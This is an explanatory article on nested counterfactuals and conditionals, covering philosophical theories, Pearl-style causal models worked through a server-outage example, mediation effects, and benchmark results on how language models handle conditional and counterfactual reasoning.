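# How well language models reason about nested counterfactuals in planning and oversight

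## What a nested counterfactual is and how its answer is worked out

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the alarm had been louder, she would have woken." A nested counterfactual contains another counterfactual. An example is the question "if no alert had gone out, and the engineer had still checked the servers as often as she would have with one, how long would the outage have lasted?" The question is about a night without an alert, but the number of checks comes from another imagined night, one with an alert. People ask such questions when they review a plan, assign blame or want the reason for a decision. They now also put them to language models, and judging the replies requires knowing the correct answer.

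Philosophers have argued about what counterfactuals mean since the 1940s. Statisticians and computer scientists later developed methods for computing the answers. The two traditions agree on most simple cases but disagree on some nested ones.

### "Didn't" and "hadn't"

A sentence of the form "if A, then C" is a conditional, with A as its antecedent and C as its consequent. English has two sorts, which a pair of examples from the philosopher Ernest Adams illustrates. Almost everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but very few accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, attributes the difference to what the hearer holds fixed. With "didn't", the hearer keeps the known fact that Kennedy was killed, so if Oswald didn't do it, someone else must have. With "hadn't", the hearer imagines history happening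 again without Oswald's shot, and Kennedy might or might not have died.

Linguists call the "didn't" sort of conditional indicative and the "hadn't" sort counterfactual. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, treat an indicative "if A, then C" as an assertion of C that is void if A turns out to be false. They set its probability equal to the probability of C given A. Earlier versions of this idea gave conditionals no truth value, so they could not explain one conditional inside another. Égré and colleagues add a third value, "neither true nor false", partly to fix this.

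### The closest possible situation

"If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room. It assumes, among other things, that there is oxygen, little wind, and a rough enough surface. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which facts we should keep when we suppose the match was struck. We can't keep all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match stayed unlit. If we keep only the facts that would still hold had someone struck the match, we are explaining one counterfactual with another.

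Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed what is still the most popular account in philosophy of when a counterfactual is true. It ranks "possible worlds", the complete ways things might have gone, by how close they are to the actual world. "If A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. For example, a match lights in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, but not in the closest worlds where someone strikes it in a room without oxygen. Adding a condition can make a true counterfactual false because the closest worlds that meet the new condition may be more distant.

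The difficulty is in defining "closest". Lewis first took it to mean overall similarity, but Kit Fine found a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes along with later repairs. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war, so overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking in which small violations of natural law count against closeness and approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. That ranking has counterexamples too. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, it lands heads, and a friend tells you that you would have won if you had bet heads. She is assuming the coin would still have landed heads, but Lewis's ranking gives little weight to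 particular facts of that kind. The linguist Angelika Kratzer complained less that the similarity theory gets particular examples wrong than that it doesn't "say enough" about them.

The theory handles nesting well, though, because it can evaluate a conditional at any world, which lets a conditional appear anywhere inside another. To evaluate "if A, then if B, C", we find the closest A-world, then the B-world closest to that one, and check whether C is true there. But the theory doesn't give a way to compute the answer in a given case.

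### A causal model of one outage

A structural causal model provides a way to compute the answer to a nested counterfactual. The model is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives a variable's value as a function of that variable's causes and of background factors that the model doesn't explain. The values of the background factors determine the values of all the variables.

Suppose a server fails one night. A monitoring system may send an alert, which wakes an engineer and also starts an automatic repair. Let X be 1 if the system sends the alert and 0 if it does not. Let M be the number of checks the engineer makes, and Y the length of the outage in minutes:

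M = 1 + 2X

Y = 10 − 2M − X + H

The engineer always checks once, and checks twice more after an alert. Each check shortens the outage by two minutes, and the automatic repair shortens it by one. The hidden variable H covers whatever else made that night's fault worse or milder than an ordinary one. For an ordinary fault, H is 0. On the night in question, the alert went out, the engineer checked three times, and the outage lasted five minutes.

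The equations describe cause and effect in one direction only. An alert makes the engineer check more, but making her check more does not send an alert. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. For Pearl, this means replacing that variable's own equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

Pearl's procedure takes three steps to work out how long the outage would have lasted if no alert had gone out that night. The first step, abduction, is to infer the hidden background H from what happened. Since 5 = 10 − 6 − 1 + H, H is 2, which means the fault was somewhat worse than usual. The second step, intervention, is to set X to 0. The third step, prediction, is to work through the remaining equations with H = 2, which gives M = 1 and Y = 10 − 2 − 0 + 2 = 10, so the alert shortened the outage by five minutes. If the evidence leaves several values of H possible,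 each is given a probability during abduction, and the prediction is an average over them.

Someone who skipped abduction and assumed an ordinary fault would answer eight. If the question states that H = 2, nothing needs to be inferred, and the question becomes interventional, meaning that it is about the result of a change when all the relevant background facts are given. The forum explainer *What is a counterfactual* makes the same point with a game of chance, where knowing what would have happened on another move requires knowing whether the die would have come up the same.

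Two causal models can agree on every observation and experiment and still disagree about what would have happened. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) describes two models of a casino with three slot machines. In the first, the casino guesses each customer's choice from her mood and arranges the payouts around the guess. In the second, choice and payout have no hidden link. In both, every machine pays out 40% of the time, whether customers choose their machines or are assigned them. But for a customer who chose machine 2, the probability that she would have won on machine 0 is 60% in the first model and 40% in the second.

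The "didn't" reading can also be used in the outage model. Suppose a manager knows only that the outage lasted five minutes and wonders whether the alert system was down. She reasons that if no alert went out, there was one check, so 5 = 10 − 2 + H and H was −3, which means the fault must have been an easy one. She is revising her view of the background to fit the five minutes, whereas answering the counterfactual means holding the background fixed and working out a new outage length.

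Pearl presents his account as a replacement for similarity. Setting "Nixon presses the button" to true changes only what is needed to get the button pressed, so the wiring stays intact and the missiles fly. The procedure can still be described as a closeness account if worlds with equal histories count as equally close, but the mechanisms determine the answer. Pearl's account requires someone to supply the equations, and the background and equations together must fix every outcome. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) rejects this universal determinism and extends Pearl's treatment to probabilistic models that have no realistic set of deterministic equations underlying them, though the outage example does not need this extension.

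### Stacked suppositions

Nesting takes three forms. A stacked supposition is a second supposition made inside the situation that a first one set up: suppose no alert, and in that case suppose two checks. A cross-world question combines one supposition with the value a variable would have had under a different one, as in "no alert, but the checks there would have been with an alert". A conditional in the antecedent is a conditional whose if-clause is itself a conditional, as in "if she would have checked three times without an alert, then..." Stacked suppositions and cross-world questions have definite answers in the outage model, with H at 2 throughout:

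| Situation | Alert (X) | Checks (M) | Outage (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| No alert | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| No alert and, in that case, two checks (stacked) | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| No alert, but the checks there would have been with one (cross-world) | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The stack is the easiest to handle because it usually reduces to a single counterfactual. Setting X to 0 (no alert) removes one equation, and setting M to 2 (two checks) removes another. Making both changes at once gives the same model, so "if no alert had gone out, then if she had checked twice" is equivalent to "if no alert had gone out and she had checked twice". Under this equivalence, which logicians call Import-Export, "if A, then if B, C" has the same truth value as "if A and B, C". Where it holds, a solver can treat the nested question as a single counterfactual with a longer if-clause and answer it without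 representing one supposition inside another.

Flattening fails when the two suppositions concern the same variable. "If she had checked twice, then if she had checked four times, how long would the outage have lasted?" has an answer in the model because the second setting overwrites the first. With the alert on, the outage would have lasted 10 − 8 − 1 + 2 = 3 minutes. The flattened version requires a night with both exactly two checks and exactly four, which is impossible, and formal treatments such as *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) allow only consistent settings as antecedents. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) has a rule for moving an inner antecedent outwards, but it applies only to sentences of restricted form.

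When a second supposition overwrites the first, part of the first can survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* reports an example from Paolo Santorio. A game-show host flips a coin to choose between the low numbers (1, 2, 3) and the high ones (4, 5, 6), then draws at random from the chosen group and gets a 1. Santorio hears a reading of "had the draw been a 5, then had it been even instead, it would have been a 4" on which it has a 50% chance of being true, because a 5 comes from the high group, whose even numbers are 4 and 6. The two suppositions can't be combined into one, since "If the host had selected 5 and an even number" is defective. On his reading, supposing a 5 also means supposing that the coin picked the high group, and this still holds after the 5 is replaced. An intervention on the number alone would not have this effect, because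 it would leave the coin flip unchanged.

The closest-world account does not validate Import-Export either, because the B-world closest to the closest A-world need not be an A-world. A result that Allan Gibbard proved in 1981 gives a more general reason for caution. If Import-Export is combined with classical logic, modus ponens (the step from "if A, C" and A to C) and one further standard rule, then "if A, C" means no more than "either not A, or C". On that meaning, any counterfactual with a false antecedent is true.

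If a causal modeller handles each supposition in a nested counterfactual by replacing an equation, the order of the suppositions doesn't matter, provided they concern different variables. But ordinary speakers may not reason that way, and *A logical and empirical study of right-nested counterfactuals* (2019) reports judgements that count against it. The paper proposes instead an intervention that changes a variable's value but keeps its dependence on its causes. In "if she had checked twice, then if no alert had gone out", she still checks twice under strict replacement, and the outage lasts eight minutes. If the equation for her checks stays in force, the missing alert brings her back to one check, and the outage lasts ten minutes. Replacement can also make modus ponens fail. "If she had checked three times, then with no alert the outage would have lasted six minutes" comes out true, and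 she did check three times, yet with no alert the outage would have lasted ten. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* treats this as a reason to look beyond the Lewis-Stalnaker reading of the counterfactual. A question containing a nested counterfactual should therefore make clear whether the earlier supposition still holds once the later one is added.

### A conditional in the antecedent

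In "If this glass would break when dropped, pack it in straw", the if-clause is itself a conditional. Such if-clauses are more common than they look, because descriptions of dispositions often imply a conditional. For example, "if the engineer were less dependent on alerts" means roughly "if she would check just as often without an alert".

Suppose she would have checked three times even without an alert. How long would the outage have lasted that night, given that the alert did go out? She did check three times that night, but under her actual habits she would have checked only once without the alert, so her equation has to change to make the supposition true. The if-clause doesn't specify the new equation. Perhaps she always checks three times, so that M = 3 whatever X is, and the outage lasts five minutes as before. Or perhaps she is more diligent in general and an alert still adds two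 checks, so that M = 3 + 2X. Then she checks five times and the outage lasts one minute. Both changes satisfy the if-clause, so choosing between them requires some view of which is smaller or more natural, and this brings back the old difficulty about closeness.

Pearl's semantics, which sets variables to values, does not settle the matter. In *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter objects that it does not cover logically complex antecedents in general, including much simpler ones with "or" and "not", and that linguists cannot accept this restriction even if modellers can. One alternative is to treat the if-clause as information. In the language of *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals*, a counterfactual can be the antecedent of a "selective" implication, which keeps only the cases where the antecedent holds and changes nothing in them. For example, given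 a hundred engineers with different habits, one would keep those who would check three times without an alert and look at their outages. This answers the "didn't" question, about what follows if she turns out to be such an engineer, but not the "hadn't" question.

### Cross-world questions and the two routes of an effect

If there is no alert but the engineer makes as many checks as she would have made with an alert, the outage lasts 10 − 6 − 0 + 2 = 6 minutes. The inner counterfactual is easy to answer on this night because the alert did go out and the log shows three checks. A solver could copy the 3 without doing any nested reasoning. The same question is harder for another night with H = 2, no alert, one check and an outage of ten minutes, because the log doesn't contain the 3. The solver has to work out from the engineer's equation that she would have made three checks with an alert,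 then use that number to compute the six-minute outage without an alert.

We can use the six-minute answer to separate the two ways the alert shortens the outage. Without the alert, the outage lasts ten minutes. If the engineer still makes the three checks the alert would have prompted, and nothing else changes, it lasts six. Adding the alert itself, with the checks held at three, reduces it to five. So four of the five minutes saved came through the engineer, and one came from the alert's direct effect, which here is the automatic repair.

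M(x) denotes the checks under alert setting x, and Y(x, m) denotes the outage when X is set to x and M to m. The natural direct effect of moving from x to x′ is the average of Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x)). *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) writes this in subscript notation as $E[Y_{x',M_x} - Y_{x,M_x}]$. With x = 1 and x′ = 0, the effect is 6 − 5 = 1, so removing the alert while keeping the checks as they were with it lengthens the outage by one minute. The first term is the nested one, because it sets X to x′ but gives M the value it would have under x. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls this quantity a "cross-world counterfactual".

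The controlled direct effect is simpler than the natural direct effect. It holds M at a value the investigator picks, so it compares two joint interventions and has no cross-world term. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps his aspirin at the level he would take untreated, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. His controlled direct effect is not zero when the investigator fixes the aspirin at some positive dose, because the drug then works. Both values are correct answers to different questions, but computing the natural effect requires knowing how much aspirin the patient would take untreated.

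Pearl also thinks courts ask for the natural effect in discrimination cases. He cites an American ruling whose test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. He reads "everything else" as including qualifications, which stay as they were before the change of race.

The split into one and four depends on the outage equation being a plain sum. If the alert also tells the engineer where to look, so that each check saves an extra minute when an alert has been sent, the equation becomes Y = 10 − 2M − XM + H, with H still 2. The outage then lasts ten minutes without an alert and three with it, a saving of seven. Sending the alert but holding the checks at one shortens the outage from ten minutes to nine, and withholding the alert but keeping the three checks shortens it from ten to six. These savings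 of one and four minutes add up to only five, because the other two minutes are saved only when the alert and the extra checks occur together.

The effects of the two routes sum to seven minutes only if the routes are added one after the other, and the split depends on the order. Switching on the alert first and then adding the checks gives one minute for the alert and six for the checks. The reverse order gives four for the checks and three for the alert. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives both splits and uses the words "pure" and "total" to distinguish the effects. Other sources use the same name for different effects. Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment withheld, which here gives four minutes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it with the treatment given, which gives six, and uses this version instead because it adds up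 with the natural direct effect to the total. A question about "the indirect effect" of this alert therefore has two defensible answers unless it specifies the definition.

### Removing the nesting

Correa and colleagues define cross-world questions precisely by allowing a broader kind of intervention. Pearl's interventions replace a variable's equation with a constant, but theirs can also replace it with a function of the background factors, in particular the function that gives a variable's value under some other intervention. So Y(0, M(1)) is the outage in a model where X is set to 0 and the engineer's equation is replaced by the value M would have had on the same night with an alert.

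Their counterfactual unnesting theorem then turns any nested counterfactual of this sort into a sum of unnested ones. For the outage it reads

P(Y(x′, M(x)) = y) = Σₘ P(Y(x′, m) = y and M(x) = m).

The proof works by sorting the possible background states by the value each one gives M(x). In the group where M(x) is 3, for example, the nested outage Y(x′, M(x)) is Y(x′, 3). Every state is in exactly one group, so adding up the groups counts every state once.

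In the running example M(1) is always 3, and the sum has a single term. Let the engineer vary, and the sum has work to do. Say that an alert gets two checks out of her on half of nights, when she is tired, and three on the others, and that H is 0 on half of nights and 2 on the rest. What is the probability that an outage lasts six minutes with no alert but the checks an alert would have prompted? If the bad faults fall on the tired nights, the outage lasts eight minutes on those and four on the others, and the probability of six is zero. If the bad faults fall on the rested nights, it lasts six minutes every time and the probability is one. If tiredness and faults have nothing to do with each other, it is one half. In all three cases M(1) has the same distribution, and so does Y(0, m) for each number of checks m. What differs is how they go together, and that is exactly what the "and" in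 the formula asks for. (The average happens to be six minutes in every case, because this equation is additive.)

The theorem removes the nesting, but the unnested terms still combine outcomes from two worlds. To observe one directly, somebody would have to run the same night twice, once with an alert to see how often the engineer checks and once without to time the outage. Randomised trials do not help, as Pearl points out, because nobody can put the same patients in both arms. The terms can be estimated if, among nights alike in some measured respect W, the checks she would make under one alert setting are independent of how long the outage would last at each fixed setting of alert and checks. The joint probability then breaks into factors that separate experiments can estimate. In the simplest models, where no hidden factor links any two of the variables, ordinary records are enough. One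 averages the difference in outage between the two alert settings over the possible numbers of checks, weighting each number by how often it occurs under the starting setting. Correa and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides, for any causal diagram and any mix of observations and experiments, whether a nested quantity can be computed from them, and it returns a formula whenever one exists.

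Someone who already has the equations and the background, as in the outage example, does not face this difficulty. They can answer a cross-world question with two ordinary computations, doing the inner one first.

Planners face nested counterfactual questions when other people react to their decisions. In Pearl's example, a firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor has to work out what the decision would achieve if the competitor behaved as it would have without the decision. If the firm announces the decision, it may later regret doing so, or argue over how much of a loss to blame on the announcement. Correa et al. and Xia et al. both include regret, blame and credit among the notions that rest on counterfactuals. Someone who oversees an automated system can ask a version of the court's question, which is whether the system would have decided the same way if one feature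 of the case had been different and the rest had stayed the same.

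## Conditionals inside conditionals in everyday language

Nested suppositions also occur in ordinary "if" sentences about future events, where they raise a puzzle about modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer C from "if A, C" and A. Modus ponens seems to be one of the safest rules of reasoning. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* cites a review of experiments in which between 89% and 100% of adults endorsed it, and some philosophers treat it as part of what "if" means.

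In *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, McGee (1985) argued that the rule can fail when the conditional's consequent is itself a conditional. Just before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with a second Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Anyone who had seen the polls could reasonably believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely than Anderson to beat Reagan.

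### The puzzle in numbers

A version with basketball teams, which later became a test for language models, is easier to calculate. Say that the Lakers have a 70% chance of winning the championship, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%, and that no other team can win. The argument runs:

1. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.
2. The Warriors won't win.
3. So if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

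Line 1 is certain, since only the Celtics remain once the other two are out. Line 2 is 75% likely. The probability of line 3 depends only on the 30 cases in a hundred where the Lakers don't win. The Warriors win 25 of those and the Celtics win five, so line 3 has a probability of 5/30, or about 17%.

Modus ponens with simple sentences can't lose this much. If "if A, C" is certain and A is 75% likely, C is at least 75% likely. Égré and colleagues, drawing on work by Reuben Stern and Stephan Hartmann, trace the difference to the probability that each case depends on. For the basketball argument, the calculation is

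P(Celtics, given no Lakers win) = 1 × P(no Warriors win, given no Lakers win) + 0 × P(Warriors win, given no Lakers win) = 1/6.

The 1 comes from line 1. Line 2 gives the Warriors' overall chance of losing, 75%, but the calculation depends on their chance of losing if the Lakers lose too, which is only one in six. The Lakers win in 70 of the 75 cases where the Warriors lose, and the if-clause of line 3 excludes those 70.

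Making line 2 more probable does not necessarily make line 3 probable. If the three teams' chances are 98.8%, 1% and 0.2%, with the Warriors at 1%, it is 99% likely that the Warriors won't win, but the probability of line 3 is still only 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. But if the Warriors drop out altogether, line 3 becomes certain.

All this assumes that the probability of "if A, C" is the probability of C given A. Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, reviews experiments in which people said how strongly they believed a simple conditional, given the probabilities of the possible cases. Most answered with the conditional probability. Some began with a different reading but switched during the experiment, and by the last tasks about 80% of responses matched the conditional probability.

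The puzzle disappears if line 3 means only "either the Lakers win or the Celtics do", which is 75% likely, and some philosophers have defended modus ponens this way. But almost nobody in the experiments Pfeifer reviews read conditionals like that. McGee had already pointed out that voters resigned to a Reagan win would not have called "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" true just because they expected him to win.

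### Which rule gives way

Line 1 sounds certain because we hear it as "if neither the Warriors nor the Lakers win, the Celtics will". Import-Export is the rule that lets a solver merge two if-clauses into one like this. McGee proved a result much like Allan Gibbard's, so anyone who rejects the "either not A, or C" reading of "if A, then C" has to restrict either Import-Export or modus ponens.

Robert Stalnaker's theory keeps modus ponens. On his account, we evaluate line 1 by going first to the closest world where the Warriors don't win, which is probably one where the Lakers do. From there we go to the closest world where the Lakers don't win, and the Warriors may well win in that one, so line 1 is not certain. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) reaches a similar result using probability. It gives sentences of the form "if A or B, then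 if not A, B" a value close to the probability of B given not A, where Import-Export would give them 1. Line 1 fits this form, since the Warriors fail to win exactly when the Lakers or the Celtics win. On this view, the argument can have a weak conclusion because it has a weak premise.

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals also keeps modus ponens and drops Import-Export, though Lewis accepted the "either not A, or C" reading for indicatives. Égré and colleagues group Matthew Mandelkern with Lewis, based on a paper in which Mandelkern limits Import-Export to cases where the middle clause contains no conditional. In other work, Mandelkern argues against modus ponens.

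McGee keeps Import-Export. He suggests that we trust modus ponens because nearly all the conditionals we meet are simple, and we have generalised too hastily from them. He sketches a theory in which we add each if-clause to a running list and then look for the closest world where everything on the list is true. It gives the same results as Stalnaker's theory for simple conditionals and makes line 1 certain.

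Égré and colleagues also keep Import-Export, but they distinguish two standards for a good inference. An inference meets the first if the conclusion is certain whenever the premises are, and the second if the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. Modus ponens meets the first standard even when the conditional is nested, but it meets the second only for simple sentences. This fits the basketball case well, since line 3 is certain once the Warriors have definitely been eliminated and improbable until then.

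There is little evidence about what ordinary speakers think line 1 means. Van Wijnbergen-Huitink, Elqayam and Over (2015), in *The Probability of Iterated Conditionals*, found virtually no earlier psychological studies of nested conditionals. They gave people sentences of the form "if p, then if q, r" and "if p and q, then r", and asked how probable the sentences were and which cases made them true or false. They report strong support for the view that people judge conditionals by conditional probability, and Égré and colleagues count the experiment as evidence for Import-Export. This favours McGee's side on what line 1 means, but the experiment did not ask people to draw McGee's inference.

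The dispute makes little difference to marking an answer. McGee would say that line 1 is certain and Stalnaker would say that it isn't, but neither has to accept that line 3 is likely. Someone who is told the odds and says that the Celtics will probably win if the Lakers don't is wrong, unless they read "if A, then C" as "either not A, or C".

### Language models in 2024

In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on the basketball puzzle and a range of other inference patterns. For each pattern, they wrote one example by hand and used other language models to help produce 19 more. They also wrote 20 versions with invented words ("if the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled"), so that the models could not rely on facts about the world. In some prompts they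 asked for only a yes or no, in others they first showed a few worked examples, and in others they told the model to reason step by step before answering.

They first measured performance on inferences whose correctness nobody disputes, where guessing would score 50%. With bare yes-or-no prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest, at 89.5%, followed by a version of GPT-4 Turbo at 87.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.3%. The worked examples made no significant difference, perhaps because they were about "and" and "or" rather than "if". Written reasoning helped a lot, especially for the weaker models. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, rose from 74% to almost 90%.

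The nested prompt described the odds in words, with the Lakers most likely to win, the Warriors close behind, and the Celtics much less likely. It then gave the nested conditional and the premise that the Warriors probably wouldn't win, and the models had to judge whether it followed that line 3 was likely. The models that did best on the other inferences all said yes when they had to answer at once. Written reasoning substantially reduced this error, but most of the best models still accepted the inference often.

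Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models learned that modus ponens works for simple sentences and then overgeneralised it to any argument of the same form. McGee explains logicians' long-standing trust in the rule the same way. The prompt showed that the Celtics were well behind the Warriors, which was enough information to avoid the mistake, so a model that answered yes seems to have relied on the argument's form rather than the odds.

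The models' answers about "must" and "might" provide better evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose we don't know where Fido the dog is. If he isn't inside, he must be outside. It is not the case that he must be outside, because for all we know he is inside. It doesn't follow that he *is* inside. Yet many models accepted inferences of this form, which look like modus tollens (inferring "not A" from "if A, C" and "not C"). Some of these models rejected the inference when the second premise said that he "might not" be outside. They also agreed that "might not" implies "not must", so they could not consistently accept the first version and reject the second. The two versions differed in that only the first had the outward form of modus tollens.

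The same thing happened with "either Fido is inside or he must be outside", and even the GPT-4 models contradicted themselves, with or without written reasoning. Holliday and colleagues then asked leading models the three questions within a single conversation, in all six possible orders. The answers were still often inconsistent, and the rate of inconsistency depended heavily on the order.

Overgeneralisation can't fully explain these results, though, because almost all the models also accepted two inferences that don't look like modus ponens or modus tollens. One goes from "the keys must be upstairs or downstairs" to "the keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs", and the other from "they might be upstairs and they might be downstairs" to "they might be both". The models may have been biased towards answering yes when an argument contained "must" or "might", and perhaps also when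 it contained a nested "if". A model that always answered yes would not have scored over 80% on the undisputed inferences, but a weaker bias would be hard to detect from the nested question alone, because its correct answer is always no.

Newer models can also lean towards answering yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must", with written reasoning switched off where possible. Each model's overall score was the lower of its scores on questions where the right answer was yes and questions where it was no. Only nine models scored above 50%, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 57%. Some models leaned towards yes, but Opus 4.7 leaned towards no.

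The wording of the questions caused many of the errors. Across all models, accuracy was 68% on questions that began "Does it follow that" and 29% on those that began "Does it not follow that". The low scores are partly due to ambiguity in the second wording, which can sound like a request for agreement. But even when Hasan and colleagues recalculated the scores without negated questions, only ten models scored above 50%.

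Their inferences include modus ponens with a merely probable premise but not with a nested conditional, so they don't show whether newer models still get McGee's puzzle wrong. Holliday and colleagues' public data includes answers from OpenAI's o1 models, which came out after they had submitted the paper, but the paper does not analyse those answers. Its results are best read as a record of models from 2024 and earlier, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

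### Comparing models with people

Holliday and colleagues conclude that the models' answers about complex conditionals don't match human judgement. They took the human judgements from the literature in philosophy, logic and linguistics rather than asking people the same questions. They acknowledge this, and add that ordinary participants might make mistakes like the models' or quite different ones.

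*Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* reports an experiment in which 79 volunteers solved control problems and problems designed to invite a tempting wrong answer. They got 76% of the control problems right but only 28% of the others, and they were about equally confident in both. A philosopher's answer to McGee's puzzle after an hour of thought is not a good guide to what a volunteer would answer in thirty seconds. A fair comparison would give the model and the volunteer the basketball prompt with the same time to reflect, or none.

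Studies have since compared language models with people on other questions about conditionals. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how 25 models and human participants interpret conditional statements in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) compares models and people on what a conditional presupposes. A similar study could compare them on nested conditionals.

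The odds show that "yes" is still the wrong answer to the basketball question, whatever people would say. Without a comparison with people, we don't know whether the mistake is peculiar to language models.

### From "doesn't" to "hadn't"

These conditionals are all of the "didn't" sort, and the calculation does not carry over to counterfactuals. Before the season, "if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will" has a probability of 17%. Suppose the Lakers then beat the Celtics in the final. Afterwards, "if the Lakers hadn't won, the Celtics would have" seems plainly true, since the Celtics were the only other team left. The early odds no longer matter, because we keep the rest of the season as it was and change only the result of the final.

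The conflict between the two rules also arises for counterfactuals. McGee thinks that Import-Export holds for them too, and he uses the election to argue against Stalnaker. It seems right that if Reagan hadn't won, then if a Republican had won, it would have been Anderson. But in the closest world where Reagan loses, Carter wins and Reagan comes second. The closest world to that one where a Republican wins is one where Reagan wins, so Stalnaker's theory wrongly picks Reagan instead of Anderson. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to Import-Export for counterfactuals, so the question remains open.

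Ordinary judgements don't settle the logic of even simple counterfactuals. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024) tested a rule that is valid in Stalnaker's theory: if A would bring B, B would bring A, and A would bring C, then B would bring C. Half of their participants broke the rule in at least one of three scenarios.

The two sorts of conditional differ most when the premises are certain. With "didn't" conditionals, nested modus ponens fails only while the premises are uncertain. Mandelkern (2020), in *A counterexample to modus ponenses*, argues that with "hadn't" conditionals it can fail even when we are sure of both premises. There was already an example in the outage model, where the engineer really did check three times. Mandelkern finds such examples hard to judge intuitively, because "if she had checked three times" suggests that she didn't. So he looks for cases where "had" doesn't suggest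 this, as when a doctor says "if he had taken arsenic, he would have shown just these symptoms" to argue that the patient did take it.

In one of his cases, a Baroness has been killed with a blunt object, and the suspects are the gardener and the plumber. There is mud and cut grass at the scene, and the gardener confesses, so the detective is certain that he did it. She also accepts that if the gardener had killed the Baroness, then if the weapon had been a wrench, the scene would have looked just as it does. But she probably shouldn't accept that if the weapon had been a wrench, the scene would have looked just as it does. The gardener most likely used a shovel, and if the weapon had been a wrench, the killer would more likely have been the plumber, who would have left grease instead of grass. The "didn't" version avoids this problem because she knows that the gardener did it, so she can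 accept that if he used a wrench, this is how the scene looks.

The detective's conclusion has another reading. Paolo Santorio pointed out, about a similar case of Mandelkern's, that we can keep the known cause fixed while we change the other detail. If the gardener is still the killer when we imagine the wrench, the conclusion is true. Mandelkern accepts that this reading exists, but thinks one natural reading on which the inference fails is enough to refute the rule. A test question therefore has to say whether the gardener is still the killer.

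If the models of 2024 did overgeneralise modus ponens, the tendency could do more harm with counterfactuals. In the basketball case, it leads to a mistake only because nobody knows yet who will win. In a review of an outage or an accident, the log often shows for certain what happened, but a model with this tendency could still reason from two true premises to a false conclusion about what would have happened. This is an inference from the basketball results, since Holliday and colleagues report only on conditionals of the "didn't" sort.

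## Nested questions about explicit causal models

A question that states its own causal model is easier to grade than one about basketball odds, because anyone can compute the answer from the stated causes. Several benchmarks for language models now consist of such questions. Some are nested, though fewer than one would expect from the labels.

### Two suppositions in a row

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025; published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 yes/no counterfactual questions. Each question lists five to nine events and the causal links between them. The events have invented names, such as Ziklo and Blaf, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. Half the answers are yes and half are no.

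The questions come in five types. A basic question takes away one event ("Would Y occur if not X instead of X?"), and a joint question changes two at once. A nested question has one supposition and then a second on top of it. A conditional question adds an observation, and a backdoor question includes an event that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. There are 200 backdoor questions and 250 of each of the other types. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference answered 200 of the questions and averaged 97.75%, but it took them four hours.

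In one nested question, with letters replacing the invented names, X causes V1, which causes V2. V1 and V2 together cause V3, which causes V4. V2 and V4 together cause V5, which causes Y. The solver has to "assume not X, and based on this assumption, further suppose not V4", then decide whether Y would still happen.

Here, "causes" means that an event happens exactly when its cause does, and "together cause" means that both causes must happen for the effect to happen. If X doesn't happen, neither does V1, so V2 and V3 don't happen either. The second supposition removes V4. V5 requires both V2 and V4, so it doesn't happen, and neither does Y.

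Chen, Singh and colleagues write this type as Y_{Z_x}, the notation for a cross-world question, but the wording fixes both X and V4, so the solver never has to work out what V4 would have been without X. This is therefore a stacked supposition about two different variables, and it is equivalent to the joint question "if neither X nor V4 had happened, would Y have happened?" Their everyday example also reduces to a joint question. A lawn sprinkler runs only when the weather is sunny and the soil is dry. The joint version is about cloudy weather and moist soil, and the nested version is about cloudy weather and then, in that case, moist soil.

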